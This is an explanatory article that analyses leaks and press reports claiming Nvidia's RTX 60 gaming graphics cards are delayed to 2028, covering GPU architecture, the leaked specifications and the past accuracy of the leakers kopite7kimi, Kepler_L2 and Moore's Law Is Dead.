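# The reported delay of Nvidia's RTX 60 gaming graphics cards to 2028

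## What are Nvidia's RTX 60 cards?

RTX 60 is the name the press expects Nvidia to give its next gaming graphics cards. Nvidia has not announced the cards or a release date. In September 2026, two hardware leakers, who publish details of unannounced products online as Kepler_L2 and kopite7kimi, wrote that the cards would not arrive until 2028.

Nvidia is an American chip designer that became known for its GeForce graphics cards for PC games and now does most of its business with data centers that train and run AI. Ahmed (2026) covered the leak for Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, under a headline that attributed the reported delay to the company's focus on data center products. Whether that explanation is plausible depends a good deal on what goes into a graphics card and how much gaming and AI chips have in common.

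### The parts of a card and their makers

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations at once. A game on a 4K screen has to fill about 8.3 million pixels, 60 or more times a second. The color of one pixel mostly doesn't depend on the color of the next, so thousands of small arithmetic units can share the work. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions that can also run in parallel, which is how Nvidia, which built its business on gaming chips, came to sell AI hardware.

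A graphics card's GPU is a die, a piece of silicon cut from a larger disc called a wafer. It sits on a circuit board with memory chips around it, and the board also carries the power circuitry, the cooler and the monitor sockets. The top card of the current RTX 50 generation is the RTX 5090. According to Nvidia's white paper, its die measures 750 square millimeters and has 92.2 billion transistors, and the card has 32 GB of GDDR7, the type of memory on current gaming cards. The die's arithmetic units come in blocks of 128, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. The full die has 192 SMs, and the RTX 5090 uses 170 of them. Dies this large often have manufacturing flaws, and Nvidia can still sell them by switching off a few blocks.

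The memory holds the textures and shapes of the scene, and the GPU reads from it constantly, so the speed of the connection matters as well as the amount of memory. That speed is the width of the connection (the memory bus) multiplied by the data rate of each line. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit bus with a data rate of 28 gigabits per second per line, which gives 1,792 GB per second after dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes. The bus width normally fixes the number of memory chips too. Each chip uses 32 bits of the bus, so the RTX 5090 has sixteen 2 GB chips, or 32 GB in total.

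Nvidia designs the die but owns no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the RTX 50 dies on a process (a generation of manufacturing technology) called 4N. It also made the RTX 40 dies on 4N, while Samsung made the RTX 30 dies. The memory comes mainly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Nvidia reportedly secured samples from all the major memory makers for its newest data center chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production*. Board partners such as Asus and MSI buy the GPUs, build cards around them and sell these to the public. Nvidia also sells some cards itself as "Founders Editions". TweakTown's *Check out these beautiful die shots of NVIDIA's new Blackwell GB202 GPU* shows an Asus card that the head of Asus China took apart. The card has a die that Nvidia designed and TSMC made, GDDR7 memory chips, and a board from Asus.

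Nvidia (2026) lists its reliance on third parties to "manufacture, assemble, package and test" its products as a business risk. The same announcement names Asus, Gigabyte and MSI as builders of its latest AI systems, so these board partners, like Nvidia, serve both the gaming and AI markets. A new GeForce generation needs a finished design, manufacturing capacity at TSMC and enough memory at about the same time, and Nvidia fully controls only the design.

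### One architecture, two families of chips

Nvidia develops a common set of building blocks for each generation, called an architecture, and arranges them into different chips for different customers. RTX 50 uses the Blackwell architecture, named after the mathematician David Blackwell. Nvidia also uses the name Blackwell for that generation's data center chips, though they are quite different from the gaming chips.

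The data center version has two dies, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure (the "reticle limit"). Together they hold 208 billion transistors, and the link between them carries 10 terabytes per second. The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is stacked memory chips right beside the dies. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* lists 192 GB of it with a speed of 8 terabytes per second, which is six times the capacity of an RTX 5090's memory and more than four times the speed. Nvidia writes on its product page that all Blackwell products have two such dies, but only the big data center chips do.

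The gaming chips are single dies with codes from GB202 to GB207, where the B stands for Blackwell. The RTX 5090 uses GB202, the largest. The RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti use GB203, which measures 378 square millimeters, and the RTX 5070 uses GB205, which measures 263. The cheaper cards use GB206 and GB207. There is no GB204, according to HWCooling's *Blackwell*. GB200, short for Grace Blackwell, is a data center product that joins Nvidia's Grace processor to Blackwell GPUs. The gaming dies have circuits for drawing images and tracing light, but very few for the high-precision arithmetic of scientific computing, which GB202 runs at 1/64 the rate of ordinary arithmetic.

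Even with a new data center chip, Nvidia still has to lay out the smaller gaming dies, have TSMC make and test them, and book production. The architecture can be in data centers for a year before gamers can buy cards that use it.

### What is official about Rubin, and what isn't

Rubin is the architecture after Blackwell. Nvidia has officially announced it for data centers, where it is already in use. Wccftech reported the announcement in January 2026, describing a GPU with 336 billion transistors and HBM4, the next version of high-bandwidth memory. Lockwood again lists two reticle-sized dies, now with 288 GB of memory. Rubin is made on N3P, one of TSMC's 3-nanometer processes, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia tapes out six Rubin AI chips on TSMC's 3nm*. In March, Nvidia (2026) presented Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs for "AI factories" and mentioned no gaming card. On 17 November, Nvidia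 announced that the racks had shipped.

Nvidia has not said that RTX 60 will use Rubin, as KitGuru pointed out when the first leaks appeared. Before the RTX 50 cards came out, TechPowerUp expected Nvidia to keep Rubin out of gaming, as it had done with Hopper and, for the most part, Volta, two earlier data center architectures. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 60 Series May Tap Rubin GPU Architecture But When?* argues instead that RTX 60 will naturally be Rubin because Nvidia is a "one-architecture company", but Hopper and Volta don't fit that description well. Past practice makes a Rubin gaming card fairly likely, but isn't enough to establish that RTX 60 will use Rubin.

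More specific evidence comes from a leak by kopite7kimi, who wrote in early January 2026 that chips with the code GR20x, R for Rubin, were for gaming. Haddi (2026) reported this on 7 January in *Nvidia's RTX 60 series GPUs will reportedly launch in the second half*, along with a launch window in late 2027 that the leaker has since moved to 2028. Kopite7kimi added that the data center chip, GR100, consists of two GR102 dies. These codes would follow the Blackwell pattern, with numbers in the 100s for the largest data center chips and in the 200s (GR202, GR203 and so on) for gaming.

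In *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 60 Series To Utilize Rubin GR20x GPU Family*, Mujtaba expected the chips to be GR202, GR203, GR205, GR206 and GR207, but labeled the list as speculation. These are the names of the Blackwell chips with the B changed to an R. The list may already be out of date. On 1 December, kopite7kimi posted the digits "2 3 4 6", which TechPowerUp interpreted in *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* to mean that there would be a GR204 and no GR205.

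### The leaked specifications

Most of the performance and memory figures in circulation come from one man's YouTube channel, RedGamingTech, in a video that Coruzant dates to 26 March 2026. Overclock3D's *Alleged Nvidia RTX 60 series GPU Specifications Leak* relays his claims that TSMC will make the chips on a 3-nanometer process, that the top card will have 32 GB of memory, and that conventional rendering will be about 30 to 35% faster than on RTX 50 and path tracing up to twice as fast. Conventional rendering, or rasterization, projects the shapes in a scene onto the screen and colors in the pixels. Path tracing simulates rays of light bouncing around the scene, which looks more realistic but takes far more computation.

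The table compares the leaked RTX 60 cards with their predecessors. The RTX 50 rows come from Nvidia's white paper, and the RTX 60 rows come from TechSpot's report of the leak.

| Card | Die | SMs on the full die | Memory bus | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | GB202 | 192 | 512-bit | 32 GB |
| "RTX 6090" (leaked) | GR202 | 192 | 512-bit | 32 GB |
| RTX 5080 | GB203 | 84 | 256-bit | 16 GB |
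| "RTX 6080" (leaked) | GR203 | no figure | 320-bit | 20 GB |
| RTX 5070 | GB205 | 50 | 192-bit | 12 GB |
| "RTX 6070" (leaked) | GR205 | no figure | 256-bit | 16 GB |

The three memory sizes follow from the bus widths if the cards use today's 2 GB chips, with sixteen chips on a 512-bit bus, ten on 320 bits and eight on 256. The leaked gains in memory speed, at least 25% for the "6080" and at least a third for the "6070", likewise follow from the wider buses. Overclock3D notes that bigger memory chips would change the amounts. The 48 or 64 GB in TweakTown's *Next-gen GeForce RTX 60 GPUs rumored to use Rubin GR20x family* is the outlet's own guess, and would require 3 GB or 4 GB chips on the same 512-bit bus.

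The largest leaked chip has 192 SMs, no more than the full version of the chip in the RTX 5090, which uses only 170 of them. Overclock3D calculates that the "RTX 6090" could have up to 12.9% more SMs than the RTX 5090, but Nvidia will probably disable some again. Clock speed could also rise. TechSpot puts it between the high 2 GHz range and the low 3s, and 2.9 GHz would be about 20% above the RTX 5090's official boost clock of 2.41 GHz. With every SM enabled, a card at that speed would be about 36% faster if games scaled perfectly, which they don't. A gain of 30 to 35% is therefore about what an informed outsider would guess from the manufacturing process and the SM count, assuming some design improvements make up for the losses.

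Doubling path-tracing performance is a bolder claim, because it would take a major redesign of the RT cores, the circuits that calculate where rays of light land. The last generation made a smaller change in the same direction. From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, Nvidia's peak figures rose 27% for ordinary arithmetic and 66% for ray tracing. These theoretical maximums are a poor guide to frame rates in a particular game, but favoring ray tracing again would at least continue what Nvidia has been doing.

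The 3-nanometer process is easier to believe. Nvidia improved on the RTX 4090 with the RTX 5090 without moving to a new process, partly by enlarging the die from 608.5 to 750 square millimeters. The reticle limit doesn't leave much room to do that again. A denser process is the obvious alternative, and TSMC already makes the data center Rubin chips on one.

The hardware news site VideoCardz rejected the detailed figures soon after they spread. According to TechSpot, VideoCardz said that final specifications did not exist yet and that the circulating spec sheets were educated guesswork. The gaming chips had reportedly not "taped out", meaning that Nvidia had not yet sent a finished design to the factory. The figures do seem to be guesswork, since many of them follow from Blackwell by simple arithmetic. The GR20x codes have a better source, a leaker with a track record on Nvidia chips.

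### RTX 60, RTX 6000 and RTX PRO 6000

Nvidia numbers its GeForce cards by generation and then by rank, so the RTX 50 generation runs from the RTX 5050 to the RTX 5090. The next generation would be RTX 60, with an RTX 6090 at the top. Some outlets call it the "RTX 6000 series", including TechSpot in *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* (2026).

The RTX 60 cards are different from the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card for work such as design and engineering. That card belongs to the current generation and has the same GB202 die as the RTX 5090, with more of the SMs enabled, according to Feedbagel's *Nvidia's Latest Graphics Architecture*. Older workstation cards also had RTX 6000 in their names, so in that line the number marks the card's rank, not its generation. The two are easy to confuse, and Tom's Hardware illustrated Ahmed's article on the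 gaming delay with a picture of RTX PRO 6000 cards. In the spring, VideoCardz reported that Nvidia was still using only internal board numbers for the gaming cards, so names such as "RTX 6090" are guesses.

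## What did the leakers say, and how have their dates changed?

Every reported RTX 60 release date comes from a leak, a newspaper's industry sources, or someone's interpretation of one of these. Kopite7kimi posts on X, usually a few short sentences at a time. Kepler_L2 gave dates mostly in replies on discussion forums. The YouTube channels RedGamingTech and Moore's Law Is Dead have also given dates, citing unnamed people in the industry.

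The table lists the main claims in order. Some dates in the first column are those of the press report, which may have appeared a day or more after the original post or video.

| Date | Who | Claim about RTX 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | RedGamingTech | 2027, possibly slipping to 2028 |
| Early January 2026 | kopite7kimi | Second half of 2027 |
| 11 January 2026 | Kepler_L2 | Before AMD's next cards |
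| 8 July 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead | Probably not in 2027 |
| 14 September 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead | First half of 2027 |
| 16 September 2026 | Kepler_L2 | 2028 |
| 21 September 2026 | kopite7kimi | 2028 |
| 20 October 2026 | Kepler_L2 | 2029 for the cheaper RTX 6060 |
| 25 November 2026 | Commercial Times (Taiwan) | Mass production planned for the end of 2027, may slip |
| 1 December 2026 | kopite7kimi | "Some schedules" exist, no date |

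### The 2027 dates

RedGamingTech mentioned 2028 ten months before the leaks that made the news. According to Notebookcheck's *RTX 60 and RDNA 5 release date leak claims substantial delay*, the channel first heard that the cards would launch in the first quarter of 2027 or early in the second. Board partners reportedly doubted this and expected late 2027 or 2028, while another source said the third or fourth quarter of 2027. These dates span more than a year, so the channel's claim would be hard to prove wrong.

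Notebookcheck called this a "substantial delay", although Nvidia hadn't announced a release date. The outlet was comparing the leak with its own estimate of late 2026 or early 2027, which it based on the timing of earlier launches. Most later reports of a "delay" have the same weakness, since they measure it from an older rumor or from Nvidia's past launches. Notebookcheck also suggested that the shortage of memory chips was the cause, but made clear that this was a guess.

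In the early January leak that included the GR20x codes, Kopite7kimi said the RTX 60 cards would launch in the second half of 2027. Mujtaba treated this as Nvidia's typical timing rather than a delay, since its launches usually fall around the end of a year or at the very start of one, when the CES trade show takes place. He did discuss the memory crisis, but as the reason Nvidia had postponed the RTX 50 Super refresh.

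Wccftech's *AMD's Next-Gen RDNA 5 Gaming GPUs Might Launch After NVIDIA's RTX 60* (2026) reported on 11 January that Kepler_L2 expected AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics cards, to launch its next generation after Nvidia's. Tech4Gamers' *AMD RDNA 5 GPUs Could Slip To Late 2027* adds that, according to the same leaker, AMD had been aiming for 2027 for some time. If AMD kept to that target, RTX 60 would have to arrive in 2027 or earlier. Kepler_L2's view in January was therefore compatible with kopite7kimi's, and by September both leakers had changed their predictions. The late 2027 date in the Tech4Gamers headline was the outlet's own deduction from Kepler_L2's launch order and kopite7kimi's release window, which together suggested that AMD might have to wait until the end of the year.

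In June, TechSpot still gave the second half of 2027 as the current expectation for Nvidia, but mentioned "chatter" about 2028. On 8 July, Notebookcheck's *Opportunity AMD will potentially fumble* relayed a claim from the channel Moore's Law Is Dead that one of its Nvidia sources did not think RTX 60 would come out in 2027. Nvidia reportedly planned to sell the RTX 50 Super cards that year instead. Notebookcheck wrote in the full headline that a leaker "confirms" the release timeline, but the channel had only one unnamed source's opinion about 2027. Notebookcheck also wrote that this matched earlier reports of a delay to 2028, so the date was already familiar to the hardware press two months before either of the better-known leakers gave it.

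### Three claims in eight days

On 14 September, however, Andreadis (2026), in *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date*, reported for TweakTown that the cards were on track for the first half of 2027. The claim evidently came from Moore's Law Is Dead, since TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* attributes the same window to that channel and adds that it included the top card, the RTX 6090. In July the channel had passed on a source's doubts about any launch in 2027. It may have had a different source in September, or Nvidia's plans may have changed in between, but the two claims can't both be right about when the cards will be released.

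Kepler_L2 contradicted the new date almost at once in a post on the AnandTech forums. Asked when the next graphics cards would come out, Kepler_L2 replied that nearly everything from Nvidia and AMD would arrive in 2028, except one AMD chip, according to TechSpot's paraphrase on 16 September. Kepler_L2 also dismissed the first-half 2027 claim outright.

Neither TechSpot nor KitGuru quoted the post. Silva paraphrased it for KitGuru in *Leaker claims next-gen gaming GPUs delayed to 2028* and credited Wccftech, where he had found it. At least three articles within a short time were based on this single forum reply, so together they count as only one source for the date.

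Kopite7kimi followed on 21 September with a post that GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028* reproduces in full. Kopite7kimi first hoped that "Jensen", meaning Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, would see how passionate everyone was and launch new gaming products soon, then wrote: "Unfortunately, GR20x is a product from 2028. That means they have postponed again." Kopite7kimi also promised to keep updates to a minimum until there was "definite news", adding "(Lessons learned)".

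The leaker kopite7kimi gave no month, list of cards or reason for the delay. "A product from 2028" could mean a launch at CES in January or one shortly before Christmas. The leaker's earlier window was the second half of 2027, so the delay could be anywhere from a few weeks to almost a year and a half. TechSpot calculated what a launch in the second half of 2028 would mean and wrote about what gamers hope for by late 2028, but kopite7kimi hadn't specified which half of the year.

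If the GR20x chips were "postponed again," Nvidia has moved its internal date for them at least twice. GamesRadar+ connects the phrase with the earlier rumors of a 2027 launch, which accounts for only one postponement. The earlier one might be the move from early to late 2027 that RedGamingTech had described, though this is speculation. Outsiders cannot tell whether a leak was wrong from the beginning or was correct until Nvidia changed its plans.

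The remark about lessons is ambiguous too. GamesRadar+ took it as an admission that the previous rumors no longer held, but it could also mean the leaker regretted publishing a date that Nvidia could still change.

### Who blamed AI?

Tom's Hardware added the data center explanation in the headline of Ahmed's article. The headline's phrase "gaming takes a back seat" follows the words "prominent leaker claims" and a dash, so it's easy to read as part of the claim. The leaker is almost certainly kopite7kimi, who had posted the same day, and that post doesn't mention data centers, AI or memory. The appeal to Huang does sound like a complaint that Nvidia is neglecting gamers.

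Other outlets added explanations on 21 September. TechSpot cited AI demand for scarce memory in its subheading and said there were "no prizes for guessing" the cause. GamesRadar+ wrote under its headline that gaming GPUs were "arguably" not a priority for Nvidia. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 6000 GPUs rumored for 2028, not next year* was more careful to mark its explanation as the writer's opinion, with "I think" before the mention of the memory crisis in its headline. TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) did not mention AI in its headline or summary, and said only that several leakers now pointed to 2028.

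It is harder to tell whether Kepler_L2 gave AI demand as a reason for the delay. TechSpot reported the leaker's view that the cards would come in 2028 "as AI accelerator demand keeps eating into available capacity", but this is indirect speech, so the explanation could be the reporter's. The headline's words "because AI pays better" look like TechSpot's own, as does a separate passage about how much more profitable data center hardware is.

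Kepler_L2 quite plausibly did say something about AI. The clause is in the sentence that reports the post, and the subject would naturally have come up in a thread about OpenAI's finances. Silva, however, relays only the dates from the same post. He discusses memory later, as his own point, when he describes how data center operators have tightened the supply for consumers.

TechSpot's account of the cause also changed. On 16 September it wrote about "capacity", which could mean production at TSMC, memory, or something else that AI accelerators need. Five days later, it wrote that one major leaker, apparently Kepler_L2, had blamed the delay on the memory crisis. Without the original wording, it isn't possible to tell which of these causes the leaker meant, if either.

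If either leaker blamed AI in September, it was Kepler_L2, and the evidence for that is a paraphrase. Kopite7kimi gave no cause. The AI explanation may well be correct, but it has to be judged on evidence about supply and profits, because the leakers' reputations add very little support.

### The RTX 6060 and a report from Taiwan

On 20 October, *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren*, an article by Niederste-Berg for the German site Hardwareluxx, cited an unnamed insider who expected no Rubin gaming cards before 2028 and a possible RTX 6060 only in 2029. The RTX 6060 would be one of the generation's cheaper cards.

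A day later, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 6060 GPU could disappoint for gaming performance* named the leaker as Kepler, a short form that Tech4Gamers had also used for Kepler_L2. Kepler had posted in a thread about the PlayStation 6's price on NeoGAF, a video game forum. When another user said people would compare the console with the RTX 6060, Kepler replied that the "6060 will launch much later" and probably wouldn't match the console's performance.

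According to TechRadar, Kepler also gave a reason, saying that Nvidia tends to take longer to release its cheaper cards when supplies are short, as memory is now. This is a clearer statement about causes than anything from September, but it only explains why an RTX 6060 might come long after an RTX 6090, not why the whole generation would start in 2028. It also doesn't change the start date, since expensive cards in 2028 and a cheap one in 2029 would fit Kepler_L2's September claim.

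Even so, the news coverage seems to have overstated the claim for a while. The headline of Niederste-Berg's article now gives 2028 as the earliest date for Rubin for gamers, but the page's address still contains the German for "only in 2029". Presumably the first headline applied the RTX 6060's date to all the gaming cards, and Hardwareluxx then corrected it. The headline also says Nvidia is prioritizing AI data centers, which isn't in the quoted part of Kepler's reply.

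The next report came from Taiwan's Commercial Times, which said Nvidia had been aiming to start mass production of RTX 60 by the end of 2027, but that the present shortages could delay this. TechPowerUp covered the report on 25 November in *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*, along with a rumor about the supply of current cards.

TechPowerUp wrote that this lined up with the leaks about a delay to 2028. The dates do fit, but on the newspaper's account, 2028 could be the original schedule. Once mass production starts, board partners still have to build the cards and ship them to shops. If production started at the very end of 2027, the cards would most likely go on sale in 2028 even if everything went to plan, and any further slip would push the launch later into 2028 or beyond. The Commercial Times may be giving the production date, and kopite7kimi the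 launch date, of the same plan.

TechPowerUp doesn't say who told the newspaper about RTX 60. It mentions Taiwanese manufacturers, but they were talking about delivery times for data center systems. Companies that build AI servers probably know how long their own orders take, but may know much less about when Nvidia will launch a gaming card.

### "Some schedules now"

Kopite7kimi posted twice more on the subject on 1 December, and TechPowerUp reported both posts. In the first, the leaker wrote that one can be "optimistic" about Rubin-based GeForce cards because there are "some schedules now". A few hours later, kopite7kimi quoted that post and added only "2 3 4 6".

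TechPowerUp read the digits as GR202, GR203, GR204 and GR206. The outlet told its readers this was speculation, and the leaker has not confirmed it, but it's a sensible guess because kopite7kimi had introduced the GR20x codes. If it's right, there would be no GR205 or GR207, at least at first. TechPowerUp's possible lineup runs from an RTX 6090 down to an RTX 6060. Even if that lineup is right, it doesn't conflict with Kepler_L2's 2029 date for the RTX 6060, since a list of chips doesn't include release dates.

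In the first post, Kopite7kimi claimed only that some schedules exist. The leaker didn't specify which ones, and a chip project has schedules for sending the finished design to the factory, testing the first samples, starting mass production and launching the product. Golberg (2026) soon gave a stronger version in *RTX 60*, an article for the French site Clubic, writing that Nvidia had reportedly begun to settle its calendar after rumors that had pushed the cards back to 2028. A reader could easily conclude that Nvidia was fixing a release date and that 2028 no longer applied.

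In September kopite7kimi promised to say as little as possible until there was definite news, so the later post is some evidence that the leaker had heard something firmer. If Nvidia has schedules for the gaming chips, an indefinite postponement is also less likely. TechPowerUp similarly concluded that Nvidia still plans to release RTX 60 at some point, but warned that the post didn't confirm an early launch.

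The word "now" may also change how to read the September claim. If the schedules are new, perhaps 2028 was never a planned launch date and kopite7kimi meant only that nothing would come out before that year. One word is weak evidence for this, and the leaker may have been referring to a more detailed version of an existing plan.

Kopite7kimi named no date on 1 December and did not withdraw 2028. Someone who had feared a delay to 2029 could be optimistic about 2028. The wording doesn't rule out a return to 2027, but doesn't suggest one. Kopite7kimi announced the September change of date plainly and would presumably do the same if the date returned to 2027.

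TechPowerUp nevertheless wrote on the same day that leakers disagree about the launch, with some pointing to late 2027 and others to 2028. It links the 2027 date to an article about the GR20x leak from January, which also came from kopite7kimi, so the two dates it cites are the same leaker's older and newer claims.

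## How far can these leakers be trusted?

Articles about the 2028 date usually vouch for the leakers in a few words. TechPowerUp credits kopite7kimi with a "strong track record" on Nvidia, and TechSpot calls Kepler_L2 "generally reliable". Neither article checks the leaker's past claims against released products. The old posts and the finished cards are public, and comparing them shows that kopite7kimi has been very good on the design of recent Nvidia chips but much less reliable on when the cards go on sale, which is what the 2028 claim is about.

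### Specifications

The table compares some past claims with the products that followed. It includes only claims that the press picked up, so it can't be used to calculate any leaker's success rate. "Cores" is Nvidia's name for the arithmetic units in an SM.

| Claim made | Leaker | Claim | Released product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | kopite7kimi | RTX 3090: 4,992 cores, 12 GB | 10,496 cores, 24 GB | Wrong |
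| May 2020 | Moore's Law Is Dead | Largest RTX 30 chip: 5,376 cores, 7 nm process | Twice as many cores, 8 nm | Wrong |
| October 2020 | kopite7kimi | RTX 3080 Ti: 9,984 cores | 10,240 cores | Close |
| By May 2022 | kopite7kimi | RTX 4090: 600 W | 450 W | Wrong |
| May 2022 | kopite7kimi | RTX 4090: 16,128 cores, 24 GB, 450 W | 16,384 cores, 24 GB, 450 W | Nearly right |
| August 2022 | kopite7kimi | RTX 4080: 9,728 cores, 16 GB, 420 W | 9,728 cores, 16 GB, 320 W | Right except for power |
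| 2023 | Kepler_L2 | No high-end card in AMD's RDNA 4 generation | Top card competes with the RTX 5070 Ti | Right |
| September 2024 | kopite7kimi | RTX 5090: 21,760 cores, 32 GB, 600 W | 21,760 cores, 32 GB, 575 W | Right except for power |

Kopite7kimi's best work is on the RTX 50 chips. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 5000 specs leak indicates 192 SM on the biggest chip* relays the leaker's pre-launch list of five chips, with the layout and memory bus of each. The entry for GB202 reads "12×8", meaning 12 clusters of 8 units, with two SMs per unit, for a total of 192 SMs. The same calculation gives 84 SMs for GB203 and 50 for GB205. All three counts and the bus widths match Nvidia's white paper. The RTX 5090 post, which Digital Trends reproduces, came out on 26 September 2024, four months before the card.

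The prediction of a 512-bit bus was less impressive. Kopite7kimi first gave that width in 2023, and TweakTown wrote that the leaker "confirms" it, but kopite7kimi withdrew it that November. Killian (2023) explains in *GeForce RTX 5090's 512-Bit Bus Rumor Busted?* that kopite7kimi had calculated the number from the size of the chip's cache, using a ratio from the previous generation, and now thought 384 bits more likely. The leaker later returned to 512 bits, which was correct. But readers had no way to tell that the original figure was a calculation rather than inside information.

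The leaked core counts for the RTX 30 cards were about half the real ones. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090 Ampere GPU to sport 4,992 CUDA cores* (Alderson, 2020) reported the March 2020 claim with some skepticism. By June, the leaked counts had settled at 5,248 cores for one version of the chip and 4,352 for another, according to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA Ampere GA102 variants more or less confirmed*. Nvidia then announced exactly twice as many, with 10,496 cores in the RTX 3090 and 8,704 in the RTX 3080. The leakers seem to have known the number of SMs but assumed that each still had 64 cores, as in the previous generation, although Nvidia had moved to 128. The 5,376 cores that Moore's Law Is Dead gave in May fit the same mistake.

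Every leaked power figure that proved wrong was too high. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4080 Rumor Tempers CUDA Core Count Expectations Slightly* repeated a rumor of about 420 watts for the RTX 4080, but Nvidia sold the card at 320 watts, as a table in Tom's Hardware's *Rumored RTX 4090 Ti Specs Posted* shows. Nvidia can lower a power limit shortly before launch, whereas the number of SMs is built into the chip. However, it can also change how many SMs it switches off. In October 2020, Wccftech reported kopite7kimi's figure of 9,984 cores for the RTX 3080 Ti. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Ti Rumored With Same CUDA Core Count* later gave 10,496 cores and 20 GB. The card launched with 10,240 cores and 12 GB, the memory size KitGuru had reported beforehand.

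Kepler_L2's good record is mostly about AMD. The RDNA 4 claim deserves some credit because it went against expectations. HotHardware's *AMD's RDNA 4 Navi 4X GPUs Rumored To Skip High-End Graphics Cards* found it surprising, since AMD had promised higher performance from that generation. Nobody can check Kepler_L2's many claims about RDNA 5, AMD's next generation, until AMD releases the chips. None of these claims concerns an Nvidia launch date, so they are weak evidence of Kepler_L2's reliability on RTX 60.

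Moore's Law Is Dead has the weakest record of the three on specifications. In 2022 its creator, Tom, reported a 600-watt RTX 4090 and said his sources had confirmed it, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new AD102-based GeForce RTX 4090*. That year he also described an Intel graphics card called the A780. Intel's graphics marketing lead replied that the company had never planned one, according to Digital Trends' *Have the Intel Arc GPUs been canceled?* (2022), and Intel never released it.

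The same article covers his claim that Intel would stop making separate graphics cards after its second generation, Battlemage. Intel's graphics chief responded by pointing to the company's existing road map. Intel later launched a Battlemage card, the B580, but that doesn't refute the video's claim that Intel would stop after that generation.

### Launch dates

| Claim made | Leaker | Claim | What happened | Result |
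|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Moore's Law Is Dead | RTX 30 launch event in September 2020 | Event and first cards in September 2020 | Right |
| May 2022 | kopite7kimi | RTX 40 in mid-July 2022 | RTX 4090 on 12 October 2022 | Three months early |
| 2022, after the 600-watt claim | Moore's Law Is Dead | RTX 4090 in October 2022 | 12 October 2022 | Right |
| May 2024 | kopite7kimi | RTX 5080 before the RTX 5090 | Both together in January 2025 | Wrong |

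Moore's Law Is Dead, the less respected source, does better on this short list. In May 2022, kopite7kimi posted only "Q3 early" for the RTX 40 debut, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 40-Series GPUs Tipped to Debut in Early Q3* (2022) reported, then narrowed this to mid-July when VideoCardz asked, according to Digital Trends. The actual date was 12 October, according to GamesRadar's *Looks like the Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 could arrive*. Moore's Law Is Dead correctly predicted the September 2020 event four months ahead, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti and GA102 "Ampere" Specs, Other Juicy Bits Revealed* (2020). But two correct predictions don't make the channel a good guide to dates, and its claims about RTX 60 contradict each other.

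Dates are harder to leak than specifications because Nvidia settles them later. The layout of a chip is fixed once the design goes to the factory, and changing it would delay the chip by months. A launch date is a business decision, and Nvidia can revise it if memory gets expensive, shops still have too many old cards, or a competitor makes a move. The RTX 50 Super cards may be an example. TechSpot mentions reports from July that they were ready, but that the price of their 3 GB memory chips was holding them back.

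A leaked date can therefore be accurate when it is posted and still turn out wrong because plans change. Mid-July may really have been Nvidia's plan in May 2022. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 latest* quotes one of Tom's sources for the October date as saying the information was confirmed "as of now, but plans can still change". HotHardware gave a similar warning about kopite7kimi's original RTX 60 window in January 2026, noting that schedules tend to slip, especially in a memory shortage.

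Sometimes there may be no firm date to leak. TechSpot reports that in June 2026 several of AMD's board partners, the companies that will build its next cards, told the Dutch site Tweakers they had little idea when those cards would arrive. Some expected them from the middle of 2027 and others in early 2028.

Forecasts improve as a launch gets close. In May 2024, Sims (2024) wrote in *Nvidia's RTX 5080 could launch before the 5090* that the top RTX 50 card would almost certainly come out that year, but it didn't. Later in 2024, when board partners already had sample chips, Notebookcheck (2024) correctly expected a January launch.

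The dated claims in the table all came less than nine months before the cards launched. Kopite7kimi's 2028 post came more than fifteen months before the earliest day it could come true, so the good results above are weak evidence for a forecast this far ahead. But a whole year is much easier to predict correctly than mid-July. The incorrect dates were too early, so if 2028 is wrong, 2029 seems more likely than 2027, although a handful of cases can't establish a pattern.

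### Where leaks come from

Board partners are an obvious source of leaks because Nvidia has to give them details of a new GPU in advance so that they can design boards and coolers for it. In 2020 VideoCardz obtained what appeared to be partners' specification sheets for the RTX 30 cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 3090, RTX 3080 Specifications Reportedly Exposed In Vendor Spec Sheets*. The leaked material pointed to a 7-nanometer process, but the gaming chips used an 8-nanometer one, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* explains, so leakers with access to a partner's documents can still be wrong. Partners' sample cards also leak, and photographs of an RTX 5090 board appeared on the Chinese forum Chiphell before launch.

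Software is a better source for outsiders because they can check it. An update to AMD's ROCm software once included a file that listed the size of unreleased chips. Kepler_L2 saved a copy before AMD removed it, according to HotHardware's *AMD Seemingly Leaks Navi 33 And 32 Core Counts*. The file correctly gave 3,840 cores for a chip called Navi 32. Drivers, the programs that let an operating system control a graphics card, can reveal new chips in the same way.

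Files that the hacking group LAPSUS$ stole from Nvidia revealed the layout of the largest RTX 40 chip early, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Ti Specs Allegedly Revealed*. Factory workers can also leak details, and customs records sometimes list test boards. Most of these sources reveal a chip's design. Driver files are unlikely to contain a launch date, so a leaker normally needs a planning document or a person who knows the date.

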